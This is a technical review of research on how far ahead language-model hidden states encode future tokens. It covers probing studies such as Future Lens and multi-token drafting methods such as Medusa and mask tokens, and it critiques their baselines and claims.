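The decline is harder to interpret, because the method would make accuracy fall towards the last layers even if late hidden states held as much information about later tokens as middle ones. A state inserted after layer $\ell$ can influence the prediction of "York" only if the position of "New" attends to it, which can happen only in the layers above $\ell$. There are 14 such layers when $\ell$ is 14, one when it is 27 and none when it is 28. At layer 28, the inserted state goes straight to the output head, so it has no effect at later offsets. The prompt also has no effect on the next-token prediction at this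 layer, which is probably why both prompts score exactly 97.0% at offset 1.

The linear readers avoid this problem because they read every layer in the same way. Nathan Labenz, who conducted the interview, described their curves as roughly flat across layers, with a slight rise. This is evidence against late layers erasing most of the information that a linear map can read.

The scores at layer 28 also serve as the missing control, because they measure how well the learned prompt does with the intervening tokens but no usable hidden state. Pal and colleagues plot these scores but don't use them as a baseline.

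### Which texts it works on

At offset 2, the learned prompt's accuracy rises with GPT-J's confidence in its next token. It is 26% in the lowest confidence range, 57% for confidence of 30% to 60%, 77% for 60% to 90%, and 95% in the highest range. The same trend appears at offsets 3 and 4. Pal and colleagues suggest that people using the method could trust its predictions more when the model is confident.

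The 48.4% figure is probably higher than the average over all text, because the choice of test positions favours confident predictions. The bigram model was tested on the same 1,000 positions, so this choice affects the absolute score more than the comparison between the two models. The texts also came from GPT-J's training data, and the model may have memorised some of the passages, which could also raise the score. Pal and colleagues describe the work as an extension of research on memorised phrases.

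Pal and colleagues found that the learned prompt did no better on multi-token names like "New York City" than it did overall, even though such names are easy to complete once they have begun. It scored 44%, 42% and 37% on names at offsets 2, 3 and 4, which is slightly below its overall results at the first two offsets and about ten points below at the last. They conclude that information about later tokens is present broadly. The paper doesn't give the number of names in the test set, so it isn't clear how precise these figures are.

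Sequences other than names can be predictable too. About 18% of the tokens at offset 2 were in lower case with no space before them, mostly pieces of longer words. Another 17% were punctuation. The paper breaks down accuracy by the type of token just read, but not by the type of token predicted, so it doesn't show how much these easy cases contribute to overall accuracy.

At layer 14 and offset 2, the learned prompt helped most when the token just read had four or more characters. It was then right 52.1% of the time, against about 24% for the linear readers. After lower-case tokens with no leading space, which often come in the middle of a word, it scored 32.5%, against at most 25.2% for the linear readers. After upper-case tokens with no leading space, it scored 23.3%, below the linear readers' 29.2% and 26.3%, although the paper's text reports that it beat them on every type of token. These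 upper-case tokens make up only 2.4% of the test set, or about 24 tokens, so the reversal could easily be chance.

### The Future Lens display

Pal and colleagues used the learned prompt to build a tool, also called Future Lens, that displays a grid with one column per input token and one row per layer. Each cell shows the four tokens read from the hidden state at that token and layer, with darker shading for more confident predictions.

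Pal and colleagues show the grid for "Marty McFly from". In the column for "from", the early layers give places, such as Havana and Oklahoma. The word "movie" first appears at layer 7, after "Australia". From layer 17, most cells contain "Back to the", usually after "movie" or a year. At layer 25, the cell reads "Back to the Future". Some predictions in the grid are wrong. At "Marty", for example, several layers give the surname "McDonough" or fragments of it.

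The project's web page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), overstates the evidence when it says that GPT-J, on reading "from", "already knows that it wants to say Back to the Future". Only one of the 28 cells in the column contains exactly that phrase, and the last three layers give different continuations. The tool also uses the soft prompt that worked best in the experiments for every layer, so differences between rows may reflect how well the prompt suits each layer as well as what the states contain.

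GPT-J has also surely seen the film's title many times, so once it has produced "Back" and has some indication that the subject is a film, it can supply "to the Future" from its own weights. Bau made a similar point in the interview. He thinks the hidden state works more like a pointer than a copy of the title, a compact vector that the model uses to look up the phrase in its weights. On his account, the soft prompt triggers this lookup, and linear maps do badly because they have no access to the weights that store the phrase.

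Bau's account would explain why such a small prompt does so much better than maps with millions of weights, but no experiment in the paper tests it directly. A simpler possibility is that the state at "in" only summarises the text so far (for instance, that it concerns a sports arena in Manhattan), and that GPT-J computes "York" only after "New" appears.

### What the experiments leave open

The transplants, which Pal and colleagues call causal interventions, show that a hidden state can steer a different run, but not that GPT-J depends on that state's information when it writes "York" in the original run. There, the position of "New" can attend directly to "Madison Square Garden", so GPT-J might predict "York" just as well if the state at "in" held no information about "York".

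Later papers sometimes overstate the results. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) cites *Future Lens* as showing that information about later tokens is "linearly decodable". That is true to a limited extent, but the 48% result needed GPT-J's own nonlinear layers. A survey, *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), says linear probes predict two or three tokens ahead from the middle layers and calls this proof that transformers build multi-step plans. The peak in the middle layers came from the learned prompt rather than from linear probes, and none of the experiments tested for planning.

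Future Lens acknowledges that it studied one model, GPT-J, mostly in English, with a training set that was small compared with GPT-J's own. It also notes that there was no earlier work to compare with, and suggests recurrent networks and models that generate several tokens in parallel as further baselines. Labenz guessed that larger models would be easier to read because their middle layers might represent meaning better. Bau said the group did not know whether this was true and needed more experiments to find out. The Future Lens experiments stopped at offset 4, but Ma and Rui have since used linear probes to look further ahead in newer models.

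## How far ahead probes can read

A probe's horizon is the largest offset at which it still predicts tokens better than a baseline that ignores the hidden state. Ma and Rui trained linear probes on ordinary text in Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at offset 8 the probes did no better than a unigram model, which implies a horizon of less than eight tokens. This is probably an underestimate, because the result depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the language model.

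### Ordinary text

Ma and Rui took 1,200 passages from the Pile, had each model continue them greedily, and saved the hidden states. For each layer and offset, they trained a separate probe to predict the token the model had written at that distance, using 1,000 passages for training and 200 for testing. Their unigram baseline used token frequencies from the models' completions, and for top-5 accuracy it always predicts the same five tokens.

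At offset 8, the probes' accuracy overlapped this baseline at every layer of all three models. Top-1 accuracy followed the same pattern. Ma and Rui conclude that hidden states don't generally contain information that probes can read about tokens that far ahead.

They ran the experiment mainly as a control for their study of rhyme, in which similar probes could often read the last word of a couplet about eight tokens in advance. It works well as a control because more training data doesn't explain the rhyme probes' better results. The rhyme probes had one training example from each couplet, while the general-text probes had about a hundred from each passage.

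The experiment is less convincing as an estimate of the horizon. The Pile mixes computer code, scientific papers and web pages. Knowing only that a text is Python should help predict the token eight places ahead, because brackets and indentation are much more common in code than in text overall. It would be very surprising if these models' hidden states didn't contain that information, so the probes probably failed to extract it.

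The margin of error is also wider than Ma and Rui's estimate of about half a percentage point. That estimate treats the 21,000 test tokens as independent, but they come from only 200 passages, and tokens in the same passage tend to share a topic and style.

### Training data and probe size

If the training passages were about as long as the test passages, they supplied roughly 105,000 tokens. The probe for Qwen3-32B has 151,936 rows of 5,120 weights, or 778 million weights, which is about 7,400 for every training example. The ratio is about 10,000 for Llama-3.1-70B and 13,400 for Gemma-3-27B. All three vocabularies have more entries than the training set has tokens, so many rows of each probe had no training example of the token they should detect.

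A shortage of training data needn't ruin the probes, since a few common tokens make up much of any text. Pal and colleagues also trained on about 100,000 positions, and their linear map to the vocabulary did about as well as a map with far fewer weights. But the shortage probably hurts probes most at long distances. Close to the current position, the signal is strong enough for a probe to find it from few examples. Further away, the hidden state may only slightly change the odds of many different tokens, and a probe needs many examples to distinguish those changes from noise.

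Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *L-MTP*, varied the amount of training data directly. They attached extra heads to ordinary models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to predict later tokens. They first trained only the heads and kept the rest of the model frozen, so at that stage each head was a nonlinear probe. The heads became more accurate as the training set grew from 1,000 examples to the full collection, although the gains weren't proportional to the amount of data. Ma and Rui used 1,000 passages, which matches the smallest of these training sets.

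Liu and colleagues also found that the heads were less accurate on the larger model in each family. They take this as a sign that next-token training makes larger models more short-sighted. However, larger models have wider hidden states, so their heads have more weights to fit with the same data, and that alone could lower accuracy.

Training probes on more data does seem to let them read further ahead. Czinczoll and colleagues, who used up to 1.6 million positions per offset, still found differences between models at offset 12 and beyond. That would be unlikely if every probe were predicting only from token frequencies. Their task was also harder because they tested on web text rather than the model's own output. Hidden states therefore probably carry some information about ordinary text past offset 8, but it is weak.

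### Grammars and paths

*Internal Planning in Language Models* examines how the horizon depends on the kind of text. The researchers trained small models with the GPT-3 Small architecture on two artificial tasks. For each task, they trained one model to predict only the next token and another to predict the next four tokens at once in the first task, or the next two in the second.

The first task uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for expanding symbols into other symbols until only tokens remain. Its sequences are 16 to 67 tokens long, and the model receives the first 8 to 24 tokens and writes the rest.

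In the second task, the prompt lists the edges of a small graph in random order, and the model must write a path from node 1 to node 2. If the edges include 11–8, 1–11 and 8–2, "1 11 8 2" is a correct answer. Paths have two intermediate nodes in the short version and four in the long version. The researchers renumbered the intermediate nodes at random in every graph, so the model can't rely on which numbers usually follow which.

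Instead of training a probe to predict later tokens, they measured how much the prefix's hidden states have in common with later ones:

1. They collected the states at every position of the prefix, in all layers but the last. For the short paths, this came to about 591,000 numbers per prompt.
2. They trained an autoencoder to compress all of these numbers into one of 256 codes, from which it then had to reconstruct them.
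3. They trained another autoencoder to compress the last-layer state behind each later prediction into one of 64 codes.
4. They counted how often each prefix code $a$ occurred with each later code $b$, and calculated the mutual information.

$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Mutual information is zero if knowing the prefix code doesn't help predict the later one. The researchers divided each result by the largest in the same experiment, so the numbers show how the information changes with distance but not its absolute amount. They number the later states from $\tau = 0$, so state $\tau$ is at offset $j = \tau + 1$.

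On the grammar, mutual information was highest at offset 1 and fell to about a fifth of that value by offset 11. It fell just as quickly in a larger model with 0.3 billion parameters. Training to predict several tokens slowed the decline slightly over the first ten offsets.

The pattern was different for paths. On short paths, the prefix code shared more information with the state that predicts the second intermediate node (offset 3) than with the state that predicts the first (offset 2). On long paths, mutual information stayed fairly high for all four intermediate nodes. The researchers compare this to a person solving the puzzle backwards from the goal.

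They also tested whether the prefix states hold information about answers that the model doesn't give. Every graph has two correct paths and at least one decoy that starts at node 1 but never reaches node 2. For graphs that the model solved, they divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about a decoy:

| Task | Training | Paths solved | Unused path ÷ decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
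| Short paths | Next token | 92% | 7.60 |
| Short paths | Several tokens | 88% | 6.29 |
| Long paths | Next token | 60% | 1.45 |
| Long paths | Several tokens | 85% | 1.82 |

All four ratios are above 1. The prompt lists the edges of both the decoys and the correct paths, so the result suggests that the model has done some computation to distinguish them. The multi-token version did better on long paths but slightly worse on short ones, and the researchers found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training.

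The measurement uses the whole prefix, and under greedy decoding the prefix determines everything that follows. The uncompressed states would therefore contain complete information about every later state, at any distance, so the long horizon on paths doesn't show that the model chose its path in advance. The decline on the grammar would reflect information that the 256 codes leave out. If the model sampled its tokens, random choices along the way would also contribute to the decline.

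The codes leave out much of the information in the original states. The typical reconstruction error was 47% of the size of those states for the grammar, 75% for short paths and 59% for long ones. An autoencoder tends to keep whatever varies most between prompts, which could help predict later tokens in some tasks but not others.

The researchers tested the method on artificial data with known mutual information. The codes put the cases in the right order, even when unrelated prefixes shared a label. This supports comparisons within a task, but not between the grammar and the paths.

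Count-based estimates also tend to be too high. With 256 and 64 codes, the excess is about 0.12 bits for a sample of 100,000 prefixes, so some of the information that seems to remain at long distances may not be real. The paper's appendix gives this bias the wrong sign, so its proposed correction would roughly double the error.

### Why the token probes showed less

The researchers also tried ordinary probes on the grammar, training a two-layer neural network for each offset to predict the token from all the prefix states of the larger model. The networks clearly beat random guessing only for the next token. Beyond that, accuracy barely changed with distance. Networks that predicted later hidden states instead of tokens were no more informative.

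*Internal Planning in Language Models* attributes this partly to a general weakness of probing, which is that a probe's score depends on how much its target varies. Any probe can perfectly predict a token that is always the same, even from a state that holds no information about it. Comparing raw scores with a baseline corrects for this.

The choice of target probably matters more. The probes' target was the exact token, while the mutual information was measured for a code, one of 64, that represents the state behind the prediction. A grammar often allows several tokens in the same place, so the prefix may reveal what kind of token is coming but not which one. Similarly, a reader of English can often tell that a noun is next without knowing which noun.

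Accuracy is also an insensitive measure, since it changes only when the probe's first guess changes. Suppose a hidden state raises the probability that the probe gives a token from 5% to 10%, but another token remains the most likely at 20%. The state holds information about the first token, which would show up in the probe's loss but not in its accuracy.

Finally, the probes' failure is weak evidence against look-ahead on the grammar, because the task was difficult. Each network received as many as 590,000 inputs, from 24 layers, 1,024 numbers per state and prefixes of up to 24 tokens.

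### Fixed wording and unknown answers

Reasoning text written by real models combines predictable and unpredictable parts. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, studied such text on 12 tasks, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They used Qwen3-32B, along with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. Their probe has this form:

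$$\hat p_j = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{GeLU}((h + e_j)A)\,B\,U\big)$$

The vector $e_j$ specifies which offset to predict. The matrix $A$ reduces the hidden state to 256 numbers, GeLU applies a simple nonlinear function, and $B$ expands the result to the hidden state's original width. The output head $U$ is the model's own and stays frozen. For Qwen3-32B, this nonlinear probe has about 2.7 million trainable weights, compared with 778 million in the linear probe of Ma and Rui.

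Top-5 accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then declined up to offset 8, the furthest that Xu and colleagues tested. It stayed high at longer distances only on rigidly structured tasks such as Parity (deciding whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list) and Cycle (deciding whether two points in a graph are connected).

But Xu and colleagues also trained probes to read the final answer, and on these same tasks those probes did no better than chance for most of the reasoning. In Parity, the probability the probe assigned to the right answer stayed around 50% while the model worked through the list, then rose above 90% after the model counted the last digit.

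These results are compatible if the readable tokens mostly belong to the fixed wording of the count. A model that goes through a list one digit at a time will repeat the same phrases, and a probe can predict them several tokens ahead, but the answer depends on steps the model hasn't yet carried out. Neither model did much better than chance on Parity when it had to answer without writing out its reasoning, so there was probably no answer for a probe to find early.

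On easier tasks, probes could sometimes roughly predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. Xu and colleagues attribute this to pattern matching rather than a worked-out plan. A single figure for how far ahead probes can read in a text can therefore be misleading, because it averages over tokens that are predictable for very different reasons.

### Layers

The apparent horizon also depends on which layer the probe reads. *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) compares Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, with a version called LayerSkip. Standard training applies the next-token loss only after the last layer. LayerSkip is trained further with the loss applied at early layers too, which encourages the model to form its prediction in earlier layers.

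They trained a linear reader for each layer at offsets 1, 2 and 3. Each reader applies a learned matrix to the hidden state and passes the result to the model's frozen output head. The matrix has about 4 million weights and starts as the identity, so before training, the last layer's reader gives the model's own next-token prediction. They trained the readers on 6,300 sequences of mathematics, code and reasoning problems and tested them on reference solutions from five benchmarks, so the test targets were not the models' own words. Both models use the same tokenizer, which allowed a comparison on identical text.

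At offset 1, the reader was more accurate on LayerSkip than on the original model at every intermediate layer, by up to 22 percentage points. At the last layer, it was at least as accurate on the original model as on LayerSkip. LayerSkip's advantage extended to offsets 2 and 3 but shrank with distance. The exception was offset 3 on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, where the reader's accuracy on the two models differed by at most one percentage point at every layer.

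Suleymanzade and colleagues conclude that training early layers to predict the next token causes them to encode later tokens as well. But the probes may only be predicting what usually follows the next token. If so, better information about that token would improve predictions at offset 2 and, to a lesser extent, offset 3, which matches the paper's results. The paper argues that a frozen output head limits the probe to information already in the state, but a matrix with 4 million weights can learn many associations between tokens and what usually follows them. Comparing the probes with a baseline that receives only the model's next-token forecast could separate these explanations.

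Under either explanation, a probe at an early layer can appear to read further ahead only because the model has been trained to predict the next token sooner. No single layer is best in every experiment. Pal and colleagues' linear readers did about equally well across layers, while Xu and colleagues read final answers best about three-quarters of the way through the network.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* applied its method to an eight-layer model trained on web text and found the most information in the last layers. It divided the prefix into blocks of 16 positions and compared each block with the states that predict offsets 1 and 2. The most recent block was the most informative, but earlier blocks still contributed.

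The researchers add that most of the recent block's information comes from its final position, but their calculation doesn't support this. Let $A$ stand for the first 15 positions in the block, $B$ for the final one and $C$ for the state behind the prediction. They want to know what $A$ adds once $B$ is known, but they calculate:

$$I(A,B;C) - I(A;C) = I(B;C \mid A)$$

This measures what the final position adds once the first 15 are known, so the low result, about 0.3 on a normalised scale, doesn't show that the first 15 add little.

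### What counts as beating the baseline

A stronger baseline shortens the horizon, even with the same model and probe. Ma and Rui's baseline used only unigram frequencies. A stronger one would use counts of which tokens tend to appear two, three or eight places after the current one. A probe that beats the unigram baseline at offset 5 may only have learned, for example, that a closing bracket often appears about five tokens after an opening one.

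Suleymanzade and colleagues report no token-count baseline for their readers, so their results are more useful for comparing the two models than for establishing how far ahead the readers can predict. The clearest evidence that a single state adds something beyond common token pairs still comes from Pal and colleagues, whose better linear reader beat bigram counts by about nine points at offset 2.

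A larger probe can predict tokens further ahead if it has enough training data, either because it extracts more information from the hidden state or because the probe itself learns regularities in the text. If it has too little data, it fits noise and can't predict as far ahead as a smaller probe.

The best-supported estimate for ordinary text is that a single hidden state gives useful but limited information about the token at offset 2 and progressively less about the next few. Beyond offset 8, the signal is so faint that probes probably need large training sets to detect it. Probes can read much further ahead on highly regular text, but much of the extra distance may come from the text's regularity rather than from the model working out later tokens in advance.

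## Getting several tokens at once from a next-token model

To speed up text generation, engineers have built methods that predict later tokens from next-token models better than the probes described so far. These methods draft several later tokens at once and have the model check them. Each method adds something to the model, such as prediction heads, extra input positions or newly trained weights. When a draft is correct, the hidden states may already have held the information, or the addition may have supplied it.

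### Drafting, checking and acceptance length

Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018), in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, set out the scheme that most later methods follow. Take "Madison Square Garden is located in" again, with greedy decoding:

1. The model predicts "New", and a drafter proposes the tokens after it, say "York", "City" and "and".
2. The model runs once on "New York City and" and gives its own next-token prediction after each of the four tokens.
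3. The program keeps "York" and "City", which match those predictions. It replaces "and" with the model's own choice, a full stop.

One run has added three tokens, exactly the ones the model would have written one at a time. As Cai, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Medusa*, checking several tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the hardware spends most of a run moving the model's weights out of memory.

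The average number of tokens per run is the acceptance length, which some papers call the acceptance rate or the mean accepted block size. The drafts start at offset 2, because the model itself supplies the token at offset 1. Let $a_i$ be how often the draft at offset $i$ is right, given that all the earlier drafts in the same run were right. With drafts up to offset $K$, the expected number of tokens per run is

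$$1 + \sum_{j=2}^{K} \prod_{i=2}^{j} a_i$$

Suppose the rates are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 at offsets 2, 3 and 4. The running products are 0.8, 0.48 and 0.192. Adding these to the one next token gives an average of 2.47 tokens per run. The same rates in reverse order give 1.83, because the program throws away every draft after a wrong one.

### Small heads on the last layer

Stern and colleagues produced drafts by adding one small feed-forward layer between the last hidden state and the output head of a trained English–German translation model. With the rest of the model frozen, this layer is much like a nonlinear probe. With one draft per run, the acceptance length was 1.51, so the draft at offset 2 was right about 51% of the time. Drafting as far as offset 10 never raised the acceptance length above 1.76.

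Fine-tuning the whole model for the new task raised the peak to 3.01. Also training it on translations written by another model, which are more predictable than human ones, raised the peak to 4.95, with a small loss of translation quality.

The contrast was sharper in a model that enlarges small images, where each token is a colour intensity from 0 to 255. The draft at offset 2 was right in 7% of runs with the model frozen and in 59% after fine-tuning. When Stern and colleagues accepted any value within 2 of the model's choice, the frozen model's accuracy rose only to 24%. Most of the image model's ability to predict ahead therefore came from fine-tuning.

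Medusa brought the same idea to chat models. It adds a separate head for each offset:

$$\hat p_j = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1 h) + h)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the last-layer hidden state, SiLU is a simple nonlinear function, and each head has its own $W_1$ and $W_2$. Because $W_1$ starts at zero and $W_2$ starts as a copy of the model's output head, every head starts out predicting the next token. With the model frozen, Cai and colleagues generated text more than 2.2 times as fast as with ordinary decoding. Training the model together with the heads raised the speedup to between 2.3 and 2.8 times.

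Some of Medusa's speed-up comes from drafting more than one token per offset. Two candidates at offset 2 and three at offset 3 make six possible continuations, and the model can check all six in one run. The heads predict without access to each other's choices, so their top candidates may not fit together, but the right pair may still be among the six. Because these extra candidates contribute to the speed-up, a head's accuracy can't be calculated from it. Mehra and colleagues complain that the method's results obscure how well the heads predict.

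### What the model implies and what heads recover

Mehra and colleagues measured accuracy directly. They computed each model's marginal forecast for offset 2 and recorded its top-5 accuracy.

They first did this with unmodified Pythia and Llama 3 models of many sizes. Larger models were more accurate, and accuracy also depended strongly on the text. The models did better on German–English translation than on open-ended writing, because the German sentence limits what can follow.

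Mehra and colleagues attribute the effect of size to larger models being more confident, concentrating 99% of their next-token probability on fewer tokens. If a model is nearly certain of "New", its implied forecast for offset 2 is almost the same as its ordinary prediction after reading "New". Accuracy at offset 2 then approaches next-token accuracy, whatever the hidden state at "in" contains. So better marginal forecasts in larger models don't show that their hidden states contain more information about later tokens.

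These first tests used only the last 20 tokens of ten texts per task, because marginalisation is slow. That gives 200 predictions per model and a margin of error of up to about seven percentage points, so the general trend is plausible, but small differences between models mean little.

To see how much of the implied forecast a single run could recover, Mehra and colleagues trained heads on 200,000 German–English sentence pairs. Each head is one transformer layer that reads the states from the model's second-to-last layer. The head for offset 2 started from random weights. In one version, the rest of the model stayed frozen. In others, they also tuned it through low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added alongside the original weights. The table gives top-5 accuracy at offset 2:

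| Pythia model | Marginalisation | Heads only | Best joint tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 68.2% | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| 1 billion | 73.0% | 59.0% | 62.3% |
| 1.4 billion | 76.0% | 57.3% | 64.2% |
| 2.8 billion | 77.7% | 60.7% | 66.7% |

For the largest model, heads alone scored 17 points below marginalisation, and joint tuning recovered only six of those points. Joint tuning also lowered accuracy at offset 1, from 85.6% with heads only to 83.6% in the version that did best at offset 2.

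The comparison slightly favours marginalisation, because Mehra and colleagues applied it to a model they had fine-tuned on the translation data, while the heads-only version kept the original weights. The fine-tuned model was only 2.5 points better at offset 1, so this probably explains a small part of the gap. The test set was again small, with 50 sentences and 1,000 predicted tokens, so the margin of error is at least three points. The gap between marginalisation and the heads is still real, but most of the joint-tuning methods were within two or three points of each other, so their ranking isn't reliable.

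### Discarded or never computed

Mehra and colleagues attribute the gap to early specialisation. Using the logit lens, they found that the middle layers of large models already came close to the final next-token prediction. They infer that these models had probably discarded information needed for offset 2.

The model may instead never have computed that information at that position. Marginalisation doesn't need it there, because the extra runs supply the token in between. A head can use only the states computed before that token appeared. Hu and colleagues proved that even a perfect next-token predictor can lack the information in its last layer.

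A middle layer's agreement with the final prediction doesn't help decide between these explanations. It shows that the layer has formed a next-token forecast, but a hidden state has thousands of dimensions and could also hold other information.

The results across model sizes are more useful for testing whether specialisation caused the gap. If it did, the gap should widen in larger models, because they specialise earlier. Heads alone fell short by 18, 14, 19 and 17 points from the smallest model to the largest, which shows no such trend.

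Mehra and colleagues also partly tested their explanation. If the later layers discard information, heads that can read earlier layers should recover it, so the researchers gave each head a learned weighted average of the states from all the layers below it. Compared with the same tuning method without the average, accuracy at offset 2 changed by +2.8, +0.5, +1.3 and −0.8 points from the smallest model to the largest. All four changes are within the margin of error, and the largest model, where specialisation should matter most, showed no gain.

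This is weak evidence against the idea that the information was available earlier. A single average blends the layers, so a head can't take one kind of information from layer 10 and another from layer 20. The weights also started equal, and Mehra and colleagues suggest the weights may have needed a higher learning rate. A better test would train a separate head on each layer. If late layers discard the information, accuracy at offset 2 should peak well before the last layer. Pal and colleagues found no marked peak of that kind with their linear readers in GPT-J.

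The heads may be part of the problem. Each had one layer and one pass through the training data to learn a task that marginalisation solves by running the whole model many times. The 60.7% is therefore a minimum for what can be read from the states. Still, the evidence fits better with the view that the model hasn't computed most of the missing information at that position. Mehra and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the model hasn't learned a good shared representation for predicting several tokens.

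### Mask tokens with trained adapters

In *Your LLM Knows the Future*, Samragh, Kundu and colleagues (2025) added input positions instead of heads, by appending up to eight placeholders, called mask tokens, to the text. Each mask token passes through every layer and can attend to the whole prefix. The model's output at the first mask forecasts the token at offset 2, the output at the second forecasts the token at offset 3, and so on.

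They motivate the method with a test on a model that had not yet been trained to use it. They appended placeholders to the question "what is two plus two?", and the right tokens for "two plus two equals four" were all among the 200 that the model scored highest. This is only one example, and the question already contains three of the answer's five words, so a model that favoured words from the prompt would also rank those three highly.

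The main experiments used Tulu3-8B, a model from the Llama 3 family. Samragh and colleagues froze its weights and trained low-rank adapters that are active only at mask tokens. For a weight matrix $W$ and an input $x$, the output is

$$y = Wx + g\,ABx$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the small trained matrices, and $g$ is 1 at a mask token and 0 everywhere else. The gate leaves the model's ordinary next-token predictions unchanged. With adapters that were active everywhere, the model's accuracy on a set of science questions fell sharply during training.

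A small network called the sampler then chooses each token using the state at the mask and the token chosen just before it. The second input lets the sampler take "New" into account when choosing "York", which separate forecasts cannot do. Training also taught the model to make each mask's final state resemble the state it has after reading the true tokens.

The acceptance lengths varied a great deal with the type of text:

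| Test | 1 mask | 2 masks | 4 masks | 8 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (factual questions) | 1.48 | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.91 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.84 | 2.58 | 3.75 | 5.22 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.86 | 2.63 | 3.87 | 5.35 |
| Average of 13 tests | 1.67 | 2.14 | 2.69 | 3.17 |

Samragh and colleagues calculate these speed-ups by counting runs of the model rather than measuring time. With one mask, the drafted token at offset 2 was right 67% of the time on average.

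The figures also give rough estimates of the later rates. On GSM8K, the first mask adds 0.84 tokens per run and the second adds 0.74, so $a_3$ is about 0.88. The same calculation gives rates between 0.77 and 0.89 through offset 9. These similar rates don't show that offset 9 is about as easy to read as offset 3, because the rate at offset 9 counts only runs in which seven drafts in a row were right, and those mostly occur in very predictable passages.

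The most informative result is that, without the sampler, the method still gave a reasonable acceptance length when $A$ and $B$ had rank 1, meaning that each adapter could change a layer's output in only one direction. Samragh and colleagues conclude that the original model already contains substantial knowledge about future tokens. Adapters that small can't store much about language, so the knowledge must come mostly from the model's own weights. But the model may use that knowledge only when it processes the masks, so the result doesn't show that the hidden states of the prefix contain information about future tokens.

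Adding the sampler improved the acceptance length more than enlarging the adapters did. One likely reason is that the token at offset 3 is much easier to predict when the drafter's input includes the token it chose for offset 2.

### Mask tokens without training

*Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* also uses masks, but without training them or changing the model's weights. The mask starts as the average of the prompt's input vectors and moves slightly towards the vector of each newly generated token. Because the forecasts are less accurate, the method takes several candidates from each mask, and the model checks them all in one run.

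The tests covered two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on writing, translation, question answering, mathematics and programming. With the two larger candidate budgets, the average acceptance length was between 1.56 and 1.74 tokens, and text generation was 1.22 to 1.48 times as fast as normal.

When there is only one mask, all of its candidates are for offset 2. A run then produces two tokens if the right one is among them and one token if it isn't, so the acceptance length minus 1 is roughly the top-$K$ accuracy at offset 2. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

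| Candidates for offset 2 | Acceptance length | Share of runs with a correct candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.42 | 42% |
| 14 | 1.62 | 62% |
| 29 | 1.73 | 73% |

These scores need a baseline, because the 29 most common tokens make up a sizeable share of any text. The paper doesn't give one for the same number of candidates. On a model of the same size and family, the trained masks of Samragh and colleagues were right 67% of the time with a single candidate. The texts differed, and the sampler had access to the token at offset 1, but much of the improvement probably comes from training.

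Untrained masks also predict little beyond offset 2. With all 29 candidates at offset 2, the acceptance length for Llama 3.1 8B was 1.73. Spreading the 29 candidates over offsets 2, 3 and 4 raised it only to 1.76. This comparison slightly understates what the masks at offsets 3 and 4 can predict, because the method extends only the most probable candidate at each offset. Still, such a small gain is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's lay summary that current models have "strong multi-step prediction capabilities".

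The researchers also compared the first mask's hidden state with the one the true token at offset 1 would have in the same position. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. In Llama 3.2 3B, the similarity rose after layer 15, reaching an average of about 0.45 when the mask's prediction was correct and about 0.35 when it was wrong.

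They prove that a high enough similarity guarantees that the right token is among the mask's top candidates. But because the proof limits the lengths of the vectors, its similarity threshold can never be lower than 0.5. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a typical correct draft, though the measured difference between correct and incorrect drafts still holds.

The mask's content hardly matters. For the 3-billion-parameter model, random mask vectors with the same statistics as the vocabulary gave an average acceptance length of 1.65, and vectors far outside the normal range gave 1.61. The information must therefore come from the prefix and the model's weights.

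### Drafting with looped models

Looped models pass each token through the same block of layers several times. Floodgates, a method from Suleymanzade and colleagues, uses one pass through the block to draft about 12 tokens from masks, which the full model then checks. The block learns to do this through low-rank adapters trained on text that the model itself generated. On two Ouro models, which normally loop four times, Floodgates produced between 4.6 and 9.0 tokens per run with greedy decoding and was three to six times as fast as normal. These acceptance lengths aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the drafting pass receives the latest token as input. Its first draft is therefore an ordinary prediction for offset 1, and only the later drafts require look-ahead.

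### Extra computation and extra learning

Samragh and colleagues propose acceptance length as a measure of how much usable information a model has about later tokens. But it more broadly measures how much a reader can infer from the prefix when that reader includes the whole model and any training it has received.

A mask gives the model another position to compute at. Suppose the state at "in" holds a forecast of "New" and nothing about "York". The mask's position can attend to that state, and the remaining layers can then predict "York" because it usually follows "New". The draft at offset 2 would be right even though no state in the prefix represented "York". The rising similarity between the mask's state and the state of the true next token fits this account, though it doesn't prove it.

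Floodgates shows that extra computation alone can greatly increase the acceptance length. On models that loop through a block 32 times, Suleymanzade and colleagues could refine the drafts with 24 further passes through the block, without more training. In one such model, Recurrent Llama 3.2, this raised the acceptance length on GSM8K from 5.9 to 20.4. The drafter read the same stored states of the prefix in both cases, so the extra tokens came from processing those states further. Generation speed rose only from 4.93 to 5.04 times normal because the extra passes took time.

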